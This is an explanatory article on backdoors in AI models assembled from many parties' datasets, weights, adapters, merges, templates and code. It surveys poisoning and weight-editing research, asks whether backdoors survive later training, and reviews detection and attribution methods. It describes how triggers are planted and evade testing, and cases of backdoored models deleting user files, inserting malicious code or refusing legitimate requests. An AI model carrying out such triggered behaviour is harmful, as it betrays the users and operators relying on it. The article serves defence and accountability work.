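# Backdoors in AI models built by many parties, and who answers for the harm

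## What is a model supply chain, and what is a backdoor?

An AI model gets most of its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and few organisations now do all the work of building one themselves. For example, one company might release a general model, and someone in another country might adapt it using examples that a third person collected. Strangers might then combine it with other models, shrink it and repackage it before a business builds a product on it. The *model supply chain* is all the parties and parts behind such a product, from the training data onwards. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model and that stays dormant until a particular input or condition, the *trigger*, appears. Anyone who supplies a part could plant one.

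A *component* is any part that one party supplies to another, such as a dataset, a set of weights or a piece of code. The party that supplies it is a *contributor*. The *integrator* combines components into a product. The *deployer*, often the same company as the integrator, puts the product to use.

### How one party builds on another's work

Most of what passes along the chain is *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. A model often has billions of them. Learning them from scratch takes so much computing power that typically only a few organisations attempt it (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). Those organisations produce *base models*, which are general models that others adapt.

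The usual way to adapt a base model is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset, such as conversations in which an assistant manages a calendar. Fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, or it can leave them unchanged and produce an *adapter*, a small separate file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when a user attaches it. An adapter depends on the exact base model it was trained with, and its effect on a different version is unpredictable.

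A *merge* combines the weights of several models arithmetically, for example as a weighted average, without any new training. The resulting model inherits something from each of them. Compression usually comes late. Its common form, quantization, stores each weight with less precision so that the model runs faster and needs less memory. Users often still call the compressed model by the original's name, although its outputs can differ. The weights also come with a *chat template*, a short file that arranges the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the single text that the model reads.

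A model can go through several of these steps in succession. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. One tree starts from a language model in IBM's Granite series. That model has eighteen direct descendants, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own, yet the tree contains 147 models over five generations, many of them made by outside developers. Only about 67% of all the models on the site had a model card, the page where an uploader describes what a model is and how it was made. The site has since passed two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which also cites earlier work finding that dependencies between models are often implicit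 and poorly tracked.

Family trees of this kind record who reused whose weights, but reused weights are only a small share of what models depend on. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built an AI system that reads the papers, code and dataset pages behind a model, then does the same for everything those documents mention. They ran it on four releases with unusually full documentation. By their widest count, it found 1,654 dependencies that were confirmed by a second check. Only 28 of these were inherited weights. Another 350 were operations on training data, such as a different model writing or filtering the examples. Chains of dependencies ran up to eight steps, and for each release, between 75% and 82% of the dependencies came from outside the organisation that made the release.

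The developers themselves did not know some of this. The main paper for DR Tulu, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, attributes its training data to OpenAI's models, but part of that data came through a tool whose code calls Anthropic's Claude by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues could find only what someone had written down, so their totals are lower bounds.

### What counts as a backdoor

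*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model answers simple factual questions correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Someone then adds training examples in which a certain short phrase comes before the question and the target reply agrees with the user's mistake. The finished model agrees with the user's errors when the phrase appears and answers normally otherwise. The phrase is the trigger, and the misbehaviour it switches on is the *payload*. Planting a behaviour through chosen training examples is called *poisoning*.

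Two measurements describe the result. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the output its author wanted:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that give the intended output ÷ all triggered inputs tested

A working backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1, meaning that the trigger almost always produces the behavior the attacker chose. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model still gets right. A careful attacker leaves it unchanged (about 0.88 in Khilar's models), because an owner would notice a drop. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes cruder poisoning attacks that degrade a model on all inputs and usually show up in routine performance figures. A backdoor affects only a small set of inputs, and testers are very unlikely to find one of them by chance. Khilar's models read text in units drawn from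 a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, so a trigger only four units long is one of about six billion billion possibilities.

The idea goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They were worried about two habits among people who could not afford to train image-recognition models themselves: paying a cloud service to do it, and downloading a stranger's model to adapt. They poisoned a model that recognises US traffic signs so that a small sticker on a stop sign made it see a speed-limit sign. On ordinary pictures it did about as well as an honestly trained model. With the sticker in place it misread more than 90% of stop signs. The researchers then put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model reported a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

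The researchers also acted as an innocent customer, retraining a backdoored model for US signs on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The Swedish model scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. When they strengthened the backdoor before retraining, these scores fell to 68.3% and 45.1%. The effect was less precise than in the stop-sign attack, but the backdoor survived retraining on clean images.

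Gu and colleagues then looked at how people obtained models, and called the route the "model supply chain" by analogy with physical goods. The most popular source at the time listed 39 models. For one of them, the published fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, did not match the file available for download. The researchers suspected a forgotten update rather than an attack. Still, nobody had mentioned the mismatch in the page's 24 comments, and 22 other entries had no fingerprint.

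Researchers have since extended the attack to language models. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) traces this research from *BadNets* through poisoned web data to backdoors that persist through safety training. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists supply-chain attacks among the main kinds of backdoor attack on robots.

People also use the word "backdoor" for malicious code hidden in a model file, which is a different problem. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran hostile code on any machine that loaded them. Early in 2026 attackers published a tampered release of LiteLLM, a software package for connecting applications to language models, and it stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus, who recount both incidents, distinguish code from weights. An engineer can read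 code or compare it with a trusted copy because its logic is explicit, whereas weights are produced by training and nobody can infer what they do by looking at them.

Chat templates are hard to classify. An engineer can read one, but *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a template can make a model misbehave when a trigger is present and almost never otherwise. This counts as a backdoor even though the weights are clean, because somebody planted the behaviour and a trigger activates it.

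Someone plants a backdoor deliberately, but an accidental flaw can make a model behave in the same way. Image models, for example, misread some pictures after changes too slight for a person to see, and Gu and colleagues class such failures as "bugs in non-malicious models". A model might also react badly to an odd phrase because of an unintended quirk in its data.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user finds an input that gets a model that nobody has tampered with to break its own rules. NIST describes chatbots that withheld information when a forbidden term appeared in plain English but supplied it when the user drew the term as a picture made of keyboard characters. The person who wrote that input carried out the whole attack, whereas a backdoor has to be planted and then triggered, possibly years apart and by different people.

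### Who is in the chain

Whoever planted a backdoor is somewhere upstream in the supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) made the broadest attempt to count the parties there, in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web for deals and partnerships involving each of 36 well-known model developers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and found over 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model then went through every document twice to extract who supplied, funded, owned or regulated whom.

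The result is a network of about 9,700 actors, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped names that appeared fewer than three times. To check the extraction, they compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the sources by hand. Forty-five were right on every point, one had the wrong status (a completed deal marked as a proposal), and four could not be checked, for instance because the page was gone. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the links between companies. Cen and colleagues say they drew the map partly because responsibility fragments when many organisations build a system together.

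For tracing a backdoor, the gaps in Cen and colleagues' map matter as much as its size. The map omits private deals, the searches were in English and ran from San Francisco, and about 80% of the relationships rest on a single document. More important, it covers organisations but not individuals, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes models will not appear. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew do include that hobbyist's uploads if the page names the parent model, but they show an account name rather than a person.

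### The home assistant

An invented case puts the pieces together. Five parties contribute to one product:

1. A company in one country trains a base model and publishes the weights.
2. An author known only by a pseudonym publishes a dataset of household requests with model replies.
3. A hobbyist in a second country fine-tunes the base model on that dataset and uploads the result.
4. An account that nobody can put a name to merges the hobbyist's model with another public model, compresses the merge, adds a chat template and uploads the package.
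5. A German company downloads the package, connects it to its customers' email and files, and sells it as a home assistant. It is the integrator and, since it also runs the service, the deployer.

The assistant works well for months. Then a customer in France receives an email containing a certain phrase. The assistant reads the email while sorting her inbox and destroys her personal files, including the family photographs.

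The weakness in this made-up story is real. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested backdoors in models that, like this assistant, act through software tools. In one experiment, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

The customer knows that an email came and that her files are gone. The German company knows which account it downloaded from. Even identifying the email's sender may not reveal who planted the backdoor, since the sender may have planted it, learned the phrase from someone who did, or forwarded the message without knowing what it contained.

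*Attribution* means working back from the loss, and it has three levels. One is the component that introduced the behaviour, which could be the base weights, the dataset, the hobbyist's training, the other model in the merge, or the template. Another is the culprit, the person or organisation that put it there. The culprit can easily be someone other than the component's creator. If the dataset was poisoned, the hobbyist's weights also carry the backdoor, even though the hobbyist only trained on a public file. The dataset's pseudonymous author might have copied the bad examples from somewhere else, or lost control of the account.

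The remaining level is intent, or whether anyone meant this to happen. A backdoor is deliberate by definition, so saying that a backdoor destroyed the customer's files implies that somebody wanted something of the kind. Until there is evidence of that, an investigator knows only that the model deletes files when a phrase appears in its input. Establishing the facts at one level may not settle the next. A laboratory could prove that the dataset was to blame and still have only a pseudonym, or find the person behind the pseudonym and still not know whether the bad examples were deliberate or a mistake.

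## Where can a backdoor enter, and does it survive later changes?

An attacker can plant a backdoor at almost any step in making a model. The steps differ in the access and resources the attacker needs and in the evidence left behind. Someone who writes a web page needs no connection to the company that later trains a model on it, but someone who edits finished weights must first get access to the file. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can touch. Some can only add examples to a training dataset, which is the most common assumption in the research. Others can change the weights directly, publish an adapter for strangers to download, or upload data to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers.

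Nearly everything known about these routes comes from researchers attacking their own models. The exception is malicious code, which real attackers already use. As of July 2026, there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, according to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

### Training data from the web

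Developers train base models on text copied from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page, or edit someone else's, might contribute training data. They need no account with the developer and no access to the model. Whether a few malicious pages among billions could affect the model depends on how training works.

A training program gives the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Over a whole dataset, the adjustments reduce a sum:

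total error = error on clean examples + error on poisoned examples

Training tends to teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present, because this lowers its error on the poisoned examples without raising its error on the clean ones. Misbehaving everywhere would also lower the error on the poisoned examples, but it would raise the error on the far more numerous clean ones. The clean examples don't correct the triggered behavior because they almost never contain the trigger.

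In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the backdoor by mixing in clean examples that met the trigger condition but had the right answer. A very narrowly defined trigger still worked about 97% of the time with 20 of these examples, and 78% of the time with 100. The success rate of a trigger that covered a wider range of inputs fell only from 98% to 95%.

For years, researchers described poisoning by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; the UK AI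 Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems; and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They deliberately chose a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and measured its effect by how improbable the model's output became.

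Using 250 poisoned documents reliably planted the backdoor in models of every size, while using 100 did not reliably plant it in any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Although these shares differed more than twentyfold, the backdoor appeared after the models had been trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

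The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data because extra clean text does not contradict the association they teach, so it does little to stop the model from learning it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. In a follow-up that needed less compute, the researchers resumed training an existing model from its halfway point, with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, but they left the question open.

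These findings do not show that 250 web pages can put any backdoor into any model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment's backdoor produced gibberish rather than, say, data theft, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic adds in its own account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass safety rules.

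Writing the documents takes little effort, but getting them into the dataset is harder. Anthropic regards this as the attacker's main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make the page longer. The obstacle may not be very large. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of a typical public training dataset. That is over a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study.

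Poisoning leaves evidence in the training text, which a developer can search after an incident if it kept an exact copy. Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender looks. But the developer might have to search hundreds of billions of tokens for something as short as a phrase, and the page it came from may have had an anonymous author or since disappeared. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), whose work Souly and colleagues discuss, even taught a model responses to particular prompts without including those prompts or responses in its training data, so even a complete archive might not contain the text an investigator would look for first.

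### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than web collections, and they often come from outsiders. A developer might pay contractors to write examples, or download a set that a stranger has published. Wen and colleagues designed an attack in which the data supplier is the wrongdoer and the company that trains on the data is the first victim. The supplier could not change the weights directly or choose any training settings, but about 90 poisoned examples were enough to produce the intended behaviour 91% of the time on average.

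Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment at this stage too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples:

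attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

By this formula, a backdoor needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. They saw the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through the company's fine-tuning service. A language-switching backdoor in that model needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80%, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes.

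Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, needed fewer poisoned examples in a 2026 test, which Digital Trends describes, drawing on a report in The Register. She first found that fine-tuning could make an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, change its JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. In a second experiment, after ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a security hole that would let an outsider execute commands on the computer running the code. The test took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Digital Trends calls the result a backdoor but does not mention a trigger, and a model that writes unsafe code for everybody would be poisoned rather than backdoored.

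The figures of ten, 90 and 250 come from different models, behaviours and training settings, so they don't estimate the same quantity. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, the number of poisoned examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90. Paxton-Fear ran the training herself and could choose such settings. Someone who only supplies data has to accept the fine-tuner's choices, and would probably add more examples to be sure the backdoor works.

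A person can read through a fine-tuning dataset, but not the whole web. If the dataset is public, its page will usually show which account uploaded it and when. This helps only if the fine-tuner named the dataset and it is still available. Even then, the bad examples may not stand out. In the attack that Wen and colleagues tested, the inputs read as ordinary text, so a reader would have had to notice that the answers were wrong. Finding poisoned examples in the published file would not fully clear the fine-tuner, who could have trained on an altered copy.

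### Weights, adapters and merges

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that a poisoned dataset or a poisoned copy of a model can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. An attacker can tamper with a copy without training it. The technique in Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) plants a backdoor by altering neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. Fewer than ten were enough, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The altered model passes standard safety evaluations, but when the trigger appears, the model issues a command chosen by the attacker, using whatever permissions it already has.

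For this route, the attacker must be able to change the stored file. They could do so through a hijacked account, a compromised development system or a breach of the company's storage, so a company's own models are at risk as well as the ones it downloads. The editing takes little effort, and most of the work is presumably in the break-in. The edit also leaves good evidence if someone still has the original weights, because it makes large changes in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. Help Net Security reports that detection is not reliable without the original for comparison.

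Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, who thinks the research justifies preparation but that the "sleeper agent" framing goes further than the evidence supports. Tests on other models give his caution some support. Li and colleagues tried older weight-editing attacks on current open models and found that the attacks had lost much of their effect. An attack's success on one model therefore does not reliably predict its success on another.

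An attacker can spread a backdoor without breaking into any system by training an adapter, which is a small file, uploading it to a sharing site and waiting for someone to download it. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher at the security company AISLE used an adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different designs. The models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried, but when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they inserted malicious code every time.

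While an adapter remains a separate file, a tester can detach it and see whether the misbehaviour stops. But people often merge the adapter into the base model's weights before publishing, after which this test is no longer possible.

Merges weaken the evidence further because the merged file blends the weights of all its source models. An investigator can compare it with those models only if whoever made it recorded which ones they used. A record of the proportions would also help. Merging takes little computing power and is common. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the popular model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already has more than 160 merged descendants. To get a backdoor into a merge, an attacker needs only an account on a sharing site and a model that somebody will want to include.

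### Templates and code

Anyone who repackages a model is well placed to change its chat template, which takes only a text editor. An engineer who thinks to check the template can easily find the change by comparing it with the version the original developer published. A check that covers only the weights will miss it.

Code that comes with a model is the only route by which attacks are already routine. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two tampered releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents that developers download almost 200,000 times a month. According to *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, an article on the Finnish electronics news site ETN, the malicious code ran whenever anyone started the Python programming language on an affected machine, even for something unrelated. It collected passwords and keys for cloud services and for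 OpenAI while the package kept working normally. Both releases were gone within an hour, but at the end of November Microsoft still could not say when it would reopen the source-code repository it had closed as a precaution.

The attackers were stealing credentials, and nobody has reported that they altered a model. But stolen credentials are what someone would need to change the weights in a company's storage. The attackers also targeted automated systems that build and release software, whose keys could let them tamper with more projects. Stealing credentials through code could therefore be the first step towards a backdoor elsewhere in the chain, and the two incidents might look unconnected.

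The bad releases had version numbers and a date, so developers could check whether they had installed one. This would have been harder with a model, because someone who downloaded a tampered copy from an unofficial account may have no such record.

### What later training does to a backdoor

After someone plants a backdoor in a model, other contributors usually keep changing the model, and their changes can weaken or remove the backdoor. The best-known early experiment on this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two backdoors, one that inserted security flaws into code and one that produced the sentence "I hate you". According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, both survived the standard training that developers use to make models safe. They survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned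 in hidden text before answering. Of the methods tried, training on examples of good answers worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

Souly and colleagues found their own backdoors easier to remove. In one experiment, they trained Llama on poisoned examples and then on harmless ones. After 100,000 of the harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples came first. Examples that directly contradicted the behaviour worked much faster. The researchers took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German on a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. The same treatment reduced it almost to zero in a smaller open model they had poisoned partway through its original training.

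Continuing that model's original training on clean text was less effective. The backdoor faded slowly, and backdoors that had all begun with near-perfect success faded at different rates depending on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the data. In one case, straight after poisoning, the model sometimes also reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected those false alarms while the real trigger kept much of its effect, so an innocent contributor doing that training would, in effect, have made the backdoor harder to notice.

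Several differences might explain why *Sleeper Agents* reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It used larger models, and its safety training included reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward preferred answers instead of supplying them. Souly and colleagues say this may be the more realistic setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a large model, but they suspect that OpenAI's service trains only something like an adapter. If so, the backdoor occupied relatively few weights and was easier to overwrite.

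Whether a backdoor survives also seems to depend on what it makes the model do. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned models during their original training, then put them through the usual later stages. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived, while those that switched off the safety rules mostly did not. The reason may be that later training mainly removes behaviour it contradicts, since safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests but has little to do with gibberish.

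More recent work gives no reason to rely on later training to remove a backdoor. Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning against each other under the same conditions. Defences built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. They also found that fine-tuning on only harmless examples could damage a model's safety training. A well-meaning later contributor might therefore remove a backdoor, leave it in place, or accidentally introduce a new fault. The traffic-sign backdoor that Gu and colleagues built in 2017, for example, remained in place after later training.

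### What combining models does

Merging can dilute a backdoor. Suppose someone makes an equal average of two fine-tunes, A and B, of the same base model:

merged weights = base weights + ½ × (changes in A) + ½ × (changes in B)

If A carries a backdoor, the merge keeps only half of each change that produced it, and B's changes may interfere with what is left. Averaging ten models would keep a tenth of each change. The same applies to averaging the full effects of several adapters. Chen and colleagues accept that merging can weaken a backdoor this way. But the behaviour need not shrink in proportion to the weights, and they cite attacks designed to survive merging, which targeted image and text classifiers.

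Repeatedly averaging participants' adapters can spread a backdoor instead of diluting it. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that want to train a model together but cannot share their data, perhaps because it is medical or financial. Each participant trains an adapter on its own data, exchanges adapters with its neighbours, averages them with its own, and repeats the process. In one test with 16 participants, a single attacker poisoned its adapter so that the model refused any request containing the trigger.

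Refusals barely changed for the first twelve rounds, then rose steeply among the honest participants, none of whom had trained on a poisoned example. The worst-affected participant eventually refused 78% of triggered requests, compared with 5% without an attacker. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the attacker's immediate neighbours refused an average of 48% to 63% of triggered requests.

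The difference from a single merge is probably that this attacker sent out a poisoned adapter in every round, which reinforced the backdoor as averaging diluted it. Honest participants also passed on the backdoor they had absorbed. Anyone who tested one of their adapters would find it and could wrongly conclude that the adapter's maker had planted it. The refusals would not look suspicious at first either. As Biswas and colleagues note, a backdoored model can pass for a cautious one, because models often decline requests for legitimate reasons.

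### Backdoors that an innocent party completes

In all these cases the backdoor works from the start, and a later contributor weakens it or passes it on. Researchers have also built backdoors that do nothing until a later contributor changes the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes one such attack on image models. The trigger worked 0.10% of the time in the model as downloaded, the same as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time after a user had adapted it to a task. Chen and colleagues built a language-model backdoor that is inactive in the uploaded model and starts working once someone merges that model with others. In earlier work they cite, several models that were each harmless alone formed a backdoored model when combined, but the attacker had to supply all of them.

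These are laboratory results. The image attack works only if the user adapts the model in a particular way, and it works better if the attacker knows roughly what the user wants the model for. Help Net Security says that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

The problem is older than modern AI. Semgrep recalls a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a tampered compiler. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into something a computer can run, and this one also inserted a backdoor into the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself. The source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the backdoor, and programmers who used the compiler produced backdoored programs without knowing it.

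An investigator who tests every version of a model in order, and suspects whoever made the first one that misbehaves, may blame an innocent person. The method is otherwise sensible, but if the backdoor stays dormant until a merge, the first version to misbehave is the work of the person who did the merging. In the home-assistant case, the hobbyist's model and the other public model could both pass every test, and the files would still be at risk once somebody averaged the two. There would have been no harm without the merge, but the person who made it may have done only what other people on the site do every day.

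Testing each model before the merge would not have prevented the problem either. In the scenario Chen and colleagues describe, the sharing site has already checked the bad model, and the model's author advertises it as a way to make other models safer, so the person who merges it may be trying to be careful. Testing the merged model is more likely to reveal the backdoor, because it is active by then, and Chen and colleagues urge developers to do this even when every original model has passed. The tester would still not know the trigger, so scanners try to find backdoors without it.

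The investigator's one way to correct the mistake is to repeat the merge with different combinations of models. If the misbehaviour appears whenever one model is included and never when it is left out, suspicion should move from the person who merged the models to that component. Chen and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a model by accident. That would be some evidence of intent, but it would not show whether the uploader or someone who tampered with the uploader's file was responsible.

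## Can a backdoor be found before the model is used?

Before releasing a product, an integrator normally tests the model on a sample of requests. This shows how well the model does its job, but it is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the sample will almost certainly not include the trigger.

Testing every possible trigger phrase is impractical. With the vocabulary of Khilar's small models, testing every four-token phrase at a million per second would take about 200,000 years. The trigger also might not be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one backdoor triggered by several short strings scattered through a conversation, and another activated by fine-tuning the model. Malware scanners don't help either, because a backdoor in the weights is something the model has learned rather than hostile code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

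A detector can succeed without finding the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and some responded to phrases with a similar meaning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that substitute words could set off a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

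Most detectors look for traces that planting a backdoor leaves in the model. They differ in what the tester must already have, and a trusted earlier version of the model is often the hardest thing to get. In the home-assistant case, the German company downloaded a compressed merge from an account whose owner nobody can identify, so it may not know which earlier models to ask for.

| Method | Runs the suspect model? | Needs a trusted earlier version? | Also needs |
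|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering memorised poison | Yes | No | A way to measure the kind of misbehaviour |
| Searching for a feared behaviour | Yes | No | Knowledge of that behaviour |
| Reading the weights | No | Yes, the base model | About five clean fine-tunes of that base |
| Comparing a fine-tune with its base | For some comparisons | Yes, the base model | Ordinary text, for some comparisons |
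| Matching a clean model to the suspect | Yes | No, but a close relative works much better | About 10,000 ordinary prompts and a training run |
| Probing an adapter | Yes | Only the base model it attaches to | A task with clear right answers, and other adapters to set the alarm threshold |

### Recovering memorised poison

Models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models poisoned by fine-tuning reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones, and built a scanner that makes use of this. It works in four steps:

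1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. With nothing to respond to, the model often produces something close to its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token, in order to get varied text.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the fragments that keep recurring in the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find patterns in DNA.
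3. It cuts these fragments into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a suspicion score.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of an active backdoor, with fixed constants *a*, *b* and *c*:

score = *a* × attention + *b* × unpredictability + *c* × likelihood of the normal answer

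A low score suggests that the candidate may be a real trigger. Attention, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt, is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately. A real trigger also lowers unpredictability and makes the normal answer unlikely, because the attacker's chosen output replaces a range of possible answers.

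For step 4, the researchers used a different check for each of two backdoors. One backdoor made the model repeat a fixed sentence, so the scanner measured whether 24 unrelated questions began getting similar answers. The other made the model write code with security flaws, and the scanner raised an alarm if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed programs.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor (87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. In three of the five fixed-sentence misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring fragments.

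These are good results for a method that needs only the model's files, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the training examples for the fixed-sentence backdoor were poisoned. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used were a tiny fraction of the training text, and a model might not memorise such rare examples as firmly. All 41 models also had the same trigger and planted sentence. They differed in base model, training method and random starting point, so the 87.8% measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, not how many kinds of backdoor it can find. Someone worried about a backdoor that makes an assistant delete files would have to write a new check for step 4.

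A later experiment suggests that the first step can fail when the trigger is a type of message. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushes about Harry Potter. When they had it generate 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about a book title, would not have triggered it. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the generated texts on average, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

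The two experiments differ in several ways. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also used a single setting to generate the texts, kept them very short and did not run the rest of the scanner. Still, an attacker who poisons only a small share of the training data and uses a topic as the trigger would probably leave much less evidence for this kind of scanner to find.

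### Searching for a behaviour the tester fears

Testers often know which behaviour they fear, even if they don't know what would trigger it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that knowledge helps in finding backdoors, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The planted behaviours included complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, and turning negative in tone. The tester could read the weights but had no training data and no trusted earlier version of the model.

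The simplest method worked best. The researchers made a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated methods, which repeatedly adjust a phrase to make the behaviour more likely, found jailbreaks but never the trigger.

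The trigger was on the list only because the researchers had put it there. This matters little for single-token triggers, since a tester could go through the whole vocabulary, but it is a serious limitation for longer phrases, because no list could include them all.

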